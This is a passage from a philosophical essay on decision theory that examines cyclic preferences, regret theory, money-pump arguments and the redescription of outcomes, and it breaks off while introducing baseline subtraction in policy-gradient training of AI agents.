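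In Utility Cycle, B beats A by 70 + 70 = 140, and C beats B and A beats C by the same amount. When B costs $60, it still beats A by 10 + 10 = 20. All three philosophers' rules therefore lead the agent to pay the assistant. The rules differ only in what they recommend when three or more options are available.

According to David Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability*, as Gallow describes it, an agent should prefer X to Y on any menu if it would prefer X when choosing between those two alone. Barnett's rule measures how far an option falls short of an alternative, whereas Jeffrey's test checks only whether it falls short. In Utility Cycle, the agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C even when all three boxes are available.

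Adding an option never changes these preferences. If the agent may choose only an option to which it prefers nothing else, its choices satisfy contraction consistency, but it is not permitted to take any of the three boxes. According to Gallow, Barnett rejects contraction consistency, and so could permit taking a box. But Podgorski notes that Barnett doesn't try to turn the preferences into a theory of what to do, because of the difficulties with larger menus. The rule's main weakness is this lack of advice where the agent most needs it.

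Gallow thinks that cyclic preferences on a single menu are irrational and is inclined to think them impossible. Trading C for B and then B for A is a way of trading C for A, and he argues that someone who knows this can't also be firmly disposed to trade A for C. But in Utility Cycle, an agent who follows Minimal CDT, which Gallow accepts, makes each trade when it is offered separately and is final.

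### Tournaments

Podgorski's rule chooses an option without requiring a single ranking of all the options. It combines the match rule above with a method for choosing winners from the match results. He illustrates this method with the "top cycle", the smallest group in which every member beats every option outside the group. The agent may choose any option in this group.

In Utility Cycle, each box loses to another, so no group smaller than all three qualifies and the agent may take any of them. This violates contraction consistency, because the agent may take A from the full menu but not from {A, B}.

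Podgorski shows that the violations are limited. Adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible, which rules out the effect Babylon had when the traveller added up the votes. An option that beats every other is always the only permissible choice, and a dominated option is permissible only if the option that dominates it is too.

CDT lacks the second of these properties. Suppose that box C always holds $40. Boxes A and B also hold $40 each if an 80% reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take C. Otherwise, the predictor put $100 in whichever of A and B it thought the agent would not take and left the other empty. C beats both A and B by 24, so the tournament rule selects it. An agent that follows CDT and considers itself equally likely to choose each available option also takes C when the only other option is A or B. But when all three are available,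 CDT does not rank C first, whatever the agent expects to do.

The three crates are harder for the tournament rule. Crate 2 beats crate 1 by 1, crate 3 beats crate 2 by 1, and crate 1 beats crate 3 by 1,000. The top cycle contains all three, so the agent may take crate 2 or crate 3, even though whichever of those two it takes is certain to be empty. Podgorski regards this as a puzzling case in which the agent might as well pick any crate. But the tie arises because the top cycle ignores the size of each victory, and crate 1's victory over crate 3 is a thousand times larger than either of the others.

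The top cycle can also permit pure waste. Suppose Utility Cycle had a fourth option, taking B and paying $60. This option loses to B but beats A by 20. Since A beats C and C beats B, all four options belong to the top cycle. The agent may therefore pay $60 for B when B is available for free on the same menu. This choice involves no later self or change of menu, so we can't excuse it by comparing it to a tragedy of the commons.

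Podgorski doesn't insist on the top cycle, which he describes as the least selective of the methods that theorists take seriously. One alternative is the uncovered set, which removes an option if some other option has a strictly better record and loses only to options that also beat the removed one. Paying for B is then impermissible, because C beats both versions of B and the free version beats the paid one. In Utility Cycle itself, the agent may still take any of the three boxes.

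### Dropping the weakest preference

Gallow proposed in 2020 that the agent should break the cycle by using the size of each pairwise victory. He calls U(X | X) − U(Y | X) the "improvement news" for X over Y. It measures how much better than Y the agent would expect X to be if it learned that it had chosen X. The margin N(X, Y) is the improvement news for X over Y minus the improvement news for Y over X. A positive margin gives the agent a reason to prefer X to Y, and a larger margin gives a stronger reason.

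The agent lists these preferences from strongest to weakest and works down the list, deleting any preference that would complete a cycle with those already kept. The remaining preferences give a ranking. Gallow adapted the method from a voting system devised by Nicolaus Tideman.

His main example uses boxes P, Q and R and an 80% reliable predictor:

| Option | P predicted | Q predicted | R predicted |
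|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| R | 50 | 0 | 0 |

P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. The agent keeps the first two preferences and discards the third, so it takes P. If P and R are the only boxes, it takes R. The rule therefore violates contraction consistency as ordinarily stated, though it satisfies the version Gallow restricts with No New Cycles.

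When several margins are equal, their order on the list can affect the result. The agent may then choose any option that ranks first under at least one order that meets some consistency requirements. In Utility Cycle, all three margins are 140, so each box ranks first under some order and the agent is indifferent among them. Paying $60 for B never ranks first, because the preference for getting B free is never discarded.

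The most surprising results involve dominated options. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised a case in which the agent points to a black or a white box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected the agent not to choose. It is always right if the agent points with its left hand and right half the time if the agent points with its right hand, but using the right hand costs a small fee, here $1:

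| Option | Black predicted | White predicted | Expected payoff if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand, black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Left hand, white | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Right hand, black | −1 | 99 | 49 |
| Right hand, white | 99 | −1 | 49 |

Pointing to a box with the left hand always pays $1 more than pointing to the same box with the right. Each left-hand option beats the right-hand option for the same box by only 2, but loses to the right-hand option for the other box by 98. These four preferences form a cycle. Deleting the two weakest leaves both right-hand options at the top, although each is dominated by the left-hand option for the same box. The top cycle permits all four options.

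Gallow accepts this result, which matches many people's intuitions. He argues that being dominated always counts against an option, but that this reason can be outweighed when the dominating option loses badly to something else. He compares the case to God offering a person as many days in heaven as they care to name. Every number is worse than some higher number, yet it seems permissible to name one.

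This weakens the usual argument for M in Newcomb's problem, which is that M pays more in every state. The rule still selects M when L is the only alternative, but a third option can defeat a similar argument. In the original three-crate case, the two smallest margins are equal, so the rule permits either crate 1 or crate 2. If crate 3 would pay 2 instead of 1 when the demon predicted crate 2, the weakest preference is the one for crate 2 over crate 1. The agent deletes that preference and must take crate 1, even though crate 2 never pays less than crate 1 and sometimes pays more. If instead crate 2's payoff of 1,001 rises to 1,002, the agent must take crate 2. A change of 1 in a single payoff can therefore determine whether the agent must take a crate that will contain 1,000 or one that will be empty.

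## When a cycle can be turned into a money pump

In Utility Cycle, the assistant who takes $60 from the agent relies on a predictor. A trader doesn't need one to take money from an agent that follows regret theory. If this agent cubes the differences in the three-act table, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds C, and a trader offers to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. Each swap costs 0.1, which the agent pays whatever the state. The table shows how far the new option leads the old one after the fee:

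| Swap | Lead in states 1, 2, 3 | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | −2.1, 2.9, −2.1 | 5.9 |
| B for A | 2.9, −2.1, −2.1 | 5.9 |
| A for C | −1.1, −1.1, 3.9 | 56.7 |

Every total is positive, so the agent accepts all three swaps. It ends with C again, but has 0.3 less in every state. The fees it has paid lower both sides of each later comparison equally, so its preferences don't change and the trader can start another round. The trader could also charge more, since the agent would pay up to about 0.21 to get B, the same to get A, and 1.21 to get C back.

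Minimax regret produces the same cycle. An agent that follows it would pay any amount less than 0.5 for B, less than 0.5 for A and less than 1.5 for C.

### What the pump assumes

This simple pump relies on four assumptions:

- The agent's preferences stay the same throughout.
- The agent treats each offer as a choice between two options, the one it holds and the one on offer.
- The agent doesn't plan ahead.
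- A small enough fee doesn't reverse a preference.

The assumption about fees is hard to deny, because someone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should be willing to pay something for it (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). Regret theory satisfies this condition as long as Q has no jumps.

Preferences may not stay the same. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people who realize they are in a cycle become more willing to trade off one consideration against another to escape it. But an agent that escapes this way gives up its cyclic preferences, which is what the money pump argument is used to recommend.

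The weakest assumption is that the agent doesn't plan ahead. A trader can take money from a customer who knows less, however rational the customer is. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore requires that the agent know everything the trader knows, including which offers are coming. An agent with this knowledge has several possible defences.

### Judging all the options together

Loomes and Sugden replied that under their extension of regret theory to larger menus, an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences won't keep trading around the cycle forever. In Quiggin's version, for example, the agent chooses C from the full menu, so if it knows it can have any of the three, it keeps C and refuses to trade.

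Surprise offers can still cost this agent money. Suppose it pays 0.1 to swap C for B before it learns that A will also be available. When the trader then offers A and leaves C open, the agent chooses among all three options and returns to C. It has lost 0.1, or 0.2 if the trader charges for the return, but it won't trade again.

The defence works only if earlier offers stay open. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, says that keeping them open is how Quiggin's approach blocks the money pump. If the trader withdraws each option as soon as the agent gives it up, and brings C back only at the end, the agent never has more than two options at once, so its pairwise preferences decide every trade.

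The agent could protect itself by continuing to measure regret against the best payoffs on the original menu, as an agent that follows minimax regret could do to keep to its plan. C would then always beat B, and B would always beat A, so there would be no cycle. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options the agent can still reach, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. A regret theorist has more reason than most to question this principle, since regret is about options the agent has passed up.

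Someone who controls the order of the offers can also decide which option the agent ends up with, without charging a fee. Suppose the agent compares two options, discards the loser, and compares the winner with the remaining option. If it starts with A and C, it keeps C and then gives it up for B. If it starts with B and C, it ends with A, and if it starts with A and B, it ends with C. Bar-Hillel and Margalit call this agenda manipulation and count it as a problem with cyclic preferences separate from the money pump.

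### Looking ahead

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that an agent with cyclic preferences can see where the trades are leading and refuse to trade. A standard way to model this is backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide on the offer before it, and continues back to the first.

Suppose the trader will make the three offers above but leave as soon as the agent refuses one. At the last offer, the agent would swap A for C. So accepting A at the second offer would leave it with C after paying 0.3 in fees, while refusing would leave it with B after paying 0.1. It prefers B to C, so it would refuse A. Knowing this, it can safely accept B at the first offer and will stop after that one trade.

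Rabinowicz accepted this defence until 1997, when he found a pump that defeats it. In his version the trader is persistent. There are still three rounds, but if the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round. The result then depends only on how many trades the agent makes:

| Number of trades | What the agent ends with |
|---|---|
| 0 | C |
| 1 | B, less 0.1 |
| 2 | A, less 0.2 |
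| 3 | C, less 0.3 |

The agent prefers each result to the one in the row above, so in the last round it will accept whatever the trader offers. In the middle round, it knows it will trade once more whatever it does now, so accepting means one more trade in total, which it prefers. The same reasoning applies in the opening round. The agent therefore makes all three trades, knowing it will end up with C and 0.3 less.

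If accepting every offer is rational, an agent that refuses one has made a mistake. A well-known objection to this use of backward induction is that it assumes the agent would still choose rationally from then on and would trust itself to do so. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible.

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pump that avoids the problem. Adapted to the three-act table, it starts with the agent holding C and consists of up to three offers:

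1. The agent may pay 1 to keep C.
2. If it refuses, it may swap C for A at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap C for B at no charge.

The trader leaves as soon as the agent accepts an offer. If only the offer of B remained, the agent would take it. When the trader offers A, the agent is therefore choosing between A and B, and it would take A. So at the start it is choosing between A and C less 1. The payoffs of C less 1 minus those of A are −2, −2 and 3. The cubes of these differences add up to 11, which is positive, so the agent accepts C less 1. It pays 1 to keep C, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. An agent that follows minimax regret also pays.

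Because accepting any offer ends the dealing, the argument does not require assuming that the agent stays rational after a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay and then refusing A were both rational. The agent would still be rational when the trader offered B, and would accept it. But the agent prefers A to B, so refusing A would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. If refusing to pay is rational, the agent must therefore take A. But it prefers C less 1 to A, so refusing to pay is irrational.

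Here the agent loses money because it looks ahead. An agent that judged each offer as if it were the last would refuse to pay for what it already had, refuse A because it preferred C, and then accept B without having paid anything.

### Sticking to a plan

An agent that could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so, would keep C without paying anything. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. It requires the agent to have a way to choose among all the possible results. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if at least one of its options is worth choosing when all are available, and "vicious" if none is. The cycle in the three-act table is benign under Quiggin's version of regret theory, but the original pairwise formula gives the agent no plan to stick to.

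Gustafsson examines six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to the money pump. An agent that prefers B to C but keeps C when the trader finally offers B acts against its own preference. If adopting the plan has changed the agent's preferences, it avoids the pump only because they are no longer cyclic, so the argument against cyclic preferences succeeds. The agent might instead keep C because it cares about keeping to its plans, but Gustafsson sees no reason to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

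That last objection is less convincing for regret theory than for preferences in general. The agent planned to keep C because it was the best of the three, and the payoffs and probabilities haven't changed since then. The only change is that the trader has withdrawn A. The dispute is therefore again about whether an option the agent can no longer have should still affect the choice.

Rabinowicz thinks resoluteness is a useful skill but not a requirement of rationality. He compares the agent at different times to a couple with shared property. Suppose a wife prefers B to C and C to A, while her husband prefers A to B. If they start with C, a trader can offer her B for C, then offer him A for B, then offer her C for A, collecting a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational trade. The couple would do better if they coordinated, but the loss doesn't show that either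 is irrational. Rabinowicz thinks the same is true of a single person who can't control her later decisions.

The comparison has the same weakness as Gallow's comparison with herders, because the husband and wife want different things but the agent's earlier and later selves do not.

### What a successful pump proves

Even if a trader can exploit an agent with foresight, it doesn't follow that the agent's preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz argues that preferences and beliefs should be judged by the grounds for them as well as by their consequences, and he gives a case in which well-founded beliefs lead to a certain loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1/5 chance that brainwashing will lower her confidence in a hypothesis to 1/2 by tomorrow. If that happens, she now thinks, the hypothesis will still have a 3/4 chance of being true. A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers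 fair:

- For 1, she gets 5 if her confidence falls to 1/2.
- For 15, she gets 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if her confidence doesn't fall to 1/2.

If her confidence doesn't fall, she gets the 15 back and loses the 1. If it does fall, she makes 4 on the first bet, but she now values the other bet at only 10, so she sells it back at that price and loses 5. She is down 1 either way, even though it is sensible to distrust opinions that result from brainwashing.

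Rabinowicz acknowledges that an agent with cyclic preferences differs from someone who expects her judgement to get worse. The agent with cyclic preferences expects them to stay the same, so it can't blame its loss on a later self that it has reason to distrust.

Gustafsson gives a more direct argument for irrationality. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on the situation she is in. If cyclic preferences force a loss in one possible situation, they are therefore irrational in every situation, even for someone who will never meet a trader able to exploit them. This argument uses the pump to test consistency and doesn't estimate how much money people with cyclic preferences are likely to lose in practice, which depends on how often anyone can control the offers they receive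 closely enough to run the pump.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) showed that an agent can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be immune to money pumps. They had to add stronger conditions to derive choices that follow a single ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two options does not depend on states where both give the same outcome. So an agent that is immune to pumps may still reverse its choices when the menu changes.

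The timing of the trades also matters. If the trader offered all three swaps as a package, the agent would see that it was exchanging C for C minus 0.3 and would refuse. Some philosophers have proposed a pump that works at a single moment, to avoid the usual objections about foresight and planning. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that parallel objections apply to this pump too.

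### Losses that need no cycle

An agent can also lose money without having cyclic preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The table gives the buyer's profit in dollars:

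| Option | Box 1 predicted | Box 2 predicted | No purchase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he expects to receive 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. An agent that follows EDT buys nothing.

An agent who follows CDT buys one of the two boxes. The seller left a box empty only if she predicted that he would buy it, and she can't have predicted that he would buy both. The probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

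No option is ratifiable, because if he supposes that he buys one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes that he buys neither, both look good. The two-step rule then falls back on EDT and declines. Benchmark theory recommends buying a box. If the seller's mistakes are divided equally between the other two predictions, each box scores about −0.71 and buying neither scores −1.08, because buying neither is a sign that both boxes are full. The match rule shared by Barnett, Podgorski and Gallow also favours buying, scoring each box about 1.4 higher than buying neither. Benchmark theory and the match rule, which were meant to improve on CDT, therefore lose the same $0.25 as CDT.

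The loss becomes certain if the seller adds an earlier offer. On Monday, after making her prediction, she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will not offer him the boxes on Tuesday. If he follows CDT, he knows he will otherwise buy a box, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer correctly only 55% of the time, rather than 75%, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the box he buys is worth about $0.95 on average. A defender of CDT might reply that nobody could predict such a buyer, and a buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict would indeed profit from the original offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a seller who sees him toss a coin could empty the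 boxes, and that some agents, such as a computer program whose code the seller has read, can't avoid being predictable.

Another reply is that CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, where it favours committing to one box before the prediction but not after it. But in that problem the agent can influence the prediction only before it is made, and nothing comparable changes between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer could follow whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday, and so refuse to pay the $0.20, but this doesn't help him when the seller simply offers the boxes, because then there is only one decision.

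Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might instead use several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy neither box, because either might be empty, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this rule exposes him to a different money pump.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider agents that prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. For a prize of $100, the agent would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. Before seeing either result, it will learn whether the two match (heads with red, or tails with black). If they match, betting on heads is the same as betting on red. If they don't,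 betting on red is the same as betting on tails, which we can assume the agent likes as much as betting on heads. Either way, it will no longer prefer heads to red.

A trader can exploit this predictable change. The agent holds a bet on heads and owes $1. It can pay another $1 to avoid the announcement. If it doesn't pay, it hears the announcement and can then swap its bet for one on red, a swap that also cancels the debt. It knows it would make the swap, since the two bets will seem equally good by then. So it is choosing between heads at a cost of $2 and red at no cost. If its preference for known odds is strong enough, it pays the extra $1, although it could have declined every offer and kept heads at a cost of $1.

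This agent's preferences are transitive and complete throughout. A follower of EDT makes the same kind of mistake in the game-show version of Newcomb's problem when she pays $60 to stop Oliver from revealing what is in the boxes. She could have listened to him and taken L anyway.

### What a trader must control

The table compares the rules discussed so far. A "yes" in the third column means the rule can violate contraction consistency. The last column lists what a trader needs to control to cause at least one of the losses described above, or a close variant.

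| Rule | Can pairwise preferences cycle? | Can choices reverse with the menu? | What a trader must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, when the choice is no evidence about the state | No | No | None of these methods works |
| Worst case over several probability distributions | No | No | What the agent learns before it chooses |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | Which options stay on offer |
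| Regret theory, extended to larger menus | Yes, if large differences get extra weight | Yes | Which options stay on offer |
| SSB utility with randomizing | Yes | No | Offers made after the draw |
| EDT | No | No | What the agent learns before it chooses |
| CDT | Yes | Yes | Payoffs that depend on a prediction of the choice |
| Any ratifiable option | Yes | No | Payoffs that depend on a prediction, and the order of offers |
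| Ratifiable option with the highest EDT value | Yes | Yes | Payoffs that depend on a prediction, and the order of offers |
| Benchmark theory | Yes | Yes | Payoffs that depend on a prediction |
| Barnett's pairwise rule | Yes | No | Payoffs that depend on a prediction |
| Podgorski's tournament rule | Yes | Yes | Payoffs that depend on a prediction |
| Gallow's rule of dropping the weakest preference | Yes | Yes | Payoffs that depend on a prediction |

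## Whether regret belongs in the description of an outcome

Every cycle so far depends on treating an option as the same whatever the agent turned down to get it. A defender of regret theory can deny this. In the three-act table, for example, C pays 4 in state 2. The agent could have had 7 if the alternative was B, but only 5 if it was A. If getting 4 in these two cases counts as two different outcomes, then "C instead of A" and "C instead of B" are different options, and an agent that takes C over A and B over C isn't ranking one option inconsistently.

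### Coarse and fine outcomes

Call an outcome coarse if its description contains only the payoff, and fine if it also contains what the agent missed or avoided. Loomes and Sugden's formula already values fine outcomes, because it adds R(x) to the utility of the payoff, where x is the lead over the alternative. With R(x) = x³/2, as before, C's 4 in state 2 is worth 4 − 13.5 = −9.5 if the agent turned down B, and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 if it turned down A. Averaging over the three states gives six options:

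| Option taken | Option turned down | Expected payoff | Expected value including regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 4 | 14.3 |
| B | C | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| A | B | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| C | B | 4 | 2.2 |
| B | A | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| A | C | 3.3 | −7 |

The last column is a single ranking, so it is transitive, and it gives the same three choices as before: A over B (5.2 to 1.8), B over C (5.5 to 2.2), and C over A (14.3 to −7). On this description the agent maximizes expected utility, and the cycle appears only if we ignore the second column.

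### The dilemma

The trouble is that anyone can do this with any cycle. The philosopher John Broome raised the problem in 1991, and for regret theory it runs as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. If outcomes are coarse, an agent that follows regret theory prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences are irrational.
3. If outcomes are fine, the cycle disappears.
4. But whenever someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, they can split X into "X instead of Y" and "X instead of Z", and their cycle disappears too.
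5. A requirement that no pairwise preferences could violate doesn't rule anything out.

Unless something limits how finely an agent may describe its outcomes, either regret theory violates transitivity or transitivity doesn't constrain preferences. Contraction consistency has the same problem. It compares choices of one option from two menus, and if every option's description includes its menu, no option is on two menus. A money pump can't settle the matter either, because whether the agent ends up with what it started with depends on which description is right.

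Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) argues against a view named after David Hume. A Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including intransitive ones. Broome argues that a moderate Humean can't limit redescription, because any limit would make it irrational for some people to prefer "X instead of Y" to "X instead of Z", and a Humean can't call a single preference irrational.

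### Good and bad reasons to redescribe

Some redescriptions are clearly right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) recounts an example of Sen's in which a guest picks one of two fruits and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just the guest's fruit. If the outcomes include the host's fruit, taking the big apple has a different outcome in each case, because it leaves the host with an orange in one and a small apple in the other. Another of Sen's characters never takes the largest slice of cake, so adding a bigger slice makes the previously largest one acceptable. Sen thought any judgement of consistency needs an outside standard, and politeness is such a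 standard in both examples.

Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are transitive if staying at home is a different outcome when it is cowardly.

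Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative and likes it when Renault is, but he has no view about returns that would explain this. Herb can split "Fiat" into different outcomes depending on the alternative, exactly as Maurice splits "home", but almost nobody would want to allow it in Herb's case.

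The difference between the two cases is harder to state. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes xү* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option stays the same as the menu grows, and that they rely on intuition and modelling skill.

### Broome's criterion and its critics

Broome counts two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them could justify a preference. He calls such a difference a justifier, and ties it to whether the outcome is actually better or worse. Maurice has a justifier if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, but Herb doesn't seem to have one, because a Fiat share earns the same whatever else was for sale.

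The criterion restores some force to transitivity, but it needs a prior account of what it is rational to care about. Filipović changes Maurice's reason to illustrate the difficulty. Maurice now expects to spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether the silliness makes staying at home a worse outcome, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice may rationally care about it, which is what the criterion was supposed to determine. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative triggers. If it doesn't count, Maurice may ask why he should give up an option he values more.

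Mamou thinks a moderate Humean can do without Broome's criterion, because Savage's theory already requires the description of a decision to include everything relevant to the agent. If Maurice cares about cowardice, it belonged in the description from the start and his preferences were never cyclic. If he doesn't care, he can't add it afterwards to excuse himself. Mamou thinks somebody should develop a separate theory of which descriptions are legitimate. Filipović objects that Mamou's requirement would also excuse Herb, because what Fiat is paired with is very relevant to him. This is right about a version of Herb who openly cares about the pairings for their own sake, since nothing in the requirement would count against him. It is less obviously right about the original Herb, who supposedly cares only about returns.

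Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity binds in some kinds of decision and not in others. This keeps the requirement strong where it applies, but we then need to specify which kinds of decision those are. Wedgwood defends benchmark theory by arguing that only the ranking within one menu matters, which avoids the question by giving up comparisons between menus.

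### Feeling regret and scoring by regret

In regret theory, whether regret belongs in the description of an outcome depends largely on whether the agent feels regret and wants to avoid it, or feels no regret and uses it only to score its options.

In 1996 James Dreier proposed a test of whether redescribed preferences are sincere. He argued that people have preferences even between outcomes they could never choose between. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, with only Rome to refuse", because if mountaineering were an option, staying home would mean refusing it. But he can imagine the two and say which he would like better. If his redescribed preferences are sincere, he should prefer being at home without the cowardice to mountaineering.

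This has problems as a general test of rationality. Mamou gives the example of Mauricette, who has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice but for a different reason. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but she is homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She fails the test when asked Maurice's question, because she prefers the mountains to home, although her choices make sense. The test would have to use a question about Rome instead, and in general would have to cover every option and every alternative. Filipović adds that Herb could pass the test, since he may well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen.

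The test is, however, a good way to find out whether regret is part of an outcome. The agent compares getting 4 after missing 7 with getting 4 after missing 5. If it minds the first more, the table of six options describes what it cares about. If it sees the two as equal, it must rank "C instead of A" level with "C instead of B", and the same holds for A and B. The six options then reduce to three, and the cycle returns.

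Many users of regret rules would give the second answer. A statistician who chooses a treatment policy by minimax regret doesn't think patients are sicker because another drug would have cured them. She uses regret to cope with unknown probabilities, and she has to defend the reversals it causes on those grounds, as Savage did when he called the rule a rule of thumb. Her situation closely resembles a case in which, according to Filipović, Broome himself rejects redescription. In that case, a new comparison brings different considerations to mind but leaves the outcome as good as it was.

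The redescription suits the agent with feelings better, but it has consequences that some defenders of regret theory won't want. By the figures above, an agent that takes C is better off when A is also on the menu, because C is then worth 14.3 instead of 4. Someone who really enjoys a narrow escape might agree. The feelings also depend on what the agent finds out. C pays 4 in every state, so the agent can't tell from its payoff whether it missed 7 or beat 2, and the two outcomes feel the same unless someone tells it the state. A person could still mind having missed 7 without ever knowing it, as people mind being deceived behind their backs, but then the unpleasantness of regret no longer separates the outcomes.

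Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people can sometimes change how they respond to such comparisons. Someone who trains herself to be less swayed by regret may end up with more money or goods.

### When value is comparative

Some writers accept the cycle rather than redescribe the outcomes to remove it. The economist Paul Anand defended intransitive preferences in the 1980s and 1990s, and Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. They start from the fact that "more likely to pay the larger amount" is not a transitive relation between gambles, just as "preferred by a majority" is not a transitive relation between candidates.

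A fund manager earns a fixed bonus if her fund does better than a rival's. She picks one of two funds and the rival gets the other. If the funds pay what A, B and C pay in the three-act table, B beats A in two of the three states, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. She should therefore choose B over A, C over B and A over C, the reverse of regret theory's cycle. In each choice, taking the other fund would halve her chance of the bonus.

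Bar-Hillel and Margalit make the same case with runners. Runner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so a gambler who bets on two-way races should back a different favourite in each. They argue that the cycle is a fact about the runners and that the gambler's bets merely reflect it. He isn't open to a money pump either. If the favourites' chances are 55%, 60% and 65%, he might pay to switch to the race with the 65% favourite, but would then stop.

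One can reply that neither the manager nor the gambler has cyclic preferences over outcomes. The manager wants the bonus, and in each choice she takes a 2/3 chance of it over a 1/3 chance. Preferring the better chance of the same prize is transitive. "B against A" and "B against C" are different bets on that prize. If the rival is sure to hold A, the manager can rank B and C by their chances of winning, and B comes out ahead. This is a redescription, but Broome's criterion permits it because the manager's contract makes the difference between the bets matter. Bar-Hillel and Margalit come close to conceding the point at the end of their paper. They suggest that choices may cycle while preferences, where people have any, do not, but they admit that they can't check this because they can't identify preferences independently of choices.

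The case for considering only the comparison is weaker outside contests. The statistician Colin Blyth imagined a diner who picks whichever pie is more likely to be the tastier, and whose choices among three pies therefore cycle. John Pratt replied that this discredits the diner's rule, not transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth on the principle, since people may pursue whatever they like, but they doubt that anyone chooses food this way. Most people would prefer a delicious pie that isn't the best available to a horrible one that is.

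Their example about shares is harder to redescribe:

- You buy 800 shares, and the next day each rises by a dollar.
- A portfolio you haven't touched in months gains $900 overnight.
- You sell 1,000 of your 2,000 shares, and the next day each rises by a dollar.

You might prefer the first to the second for the pleasure of having bought in time, the second to the third to avoid the regret of having sold, and the third to the first because $200 outweighs both feelings. These preferences cycle even though the feelings are already in the description and are the same whichever events you compare. No fixed dollar values for the feelings can justify the cycle, because the pleasure and the regret would each have to be worth more than $100 but together less than $200. You could keep all three preferences only if the dollar value of a feeling depended on what you compare it with, and Herb could say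 the same about Fiat.

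## Training AI agents on regret and on scores relative to a baseline

Regret can shape an AI agent's choices even if the agent doesn't feel it. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many of these algorithms score an action by comparing its reward with another, such as the average reward of several attempts or the best reward another policy could have earned. Some of these comparisons only make training steadier, while others change which option the agent learns to prefer.

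### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose that in some situation the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and then receives an average reward of r(a). Its overall average reward is J = Σ π(a) · r(a). Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, written ∇J. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) · ∇log π(a),

∇J = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the agent's own actions, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling actions and weighting ∇log π(a), the direction that increases the probability of action a, by the reward received.

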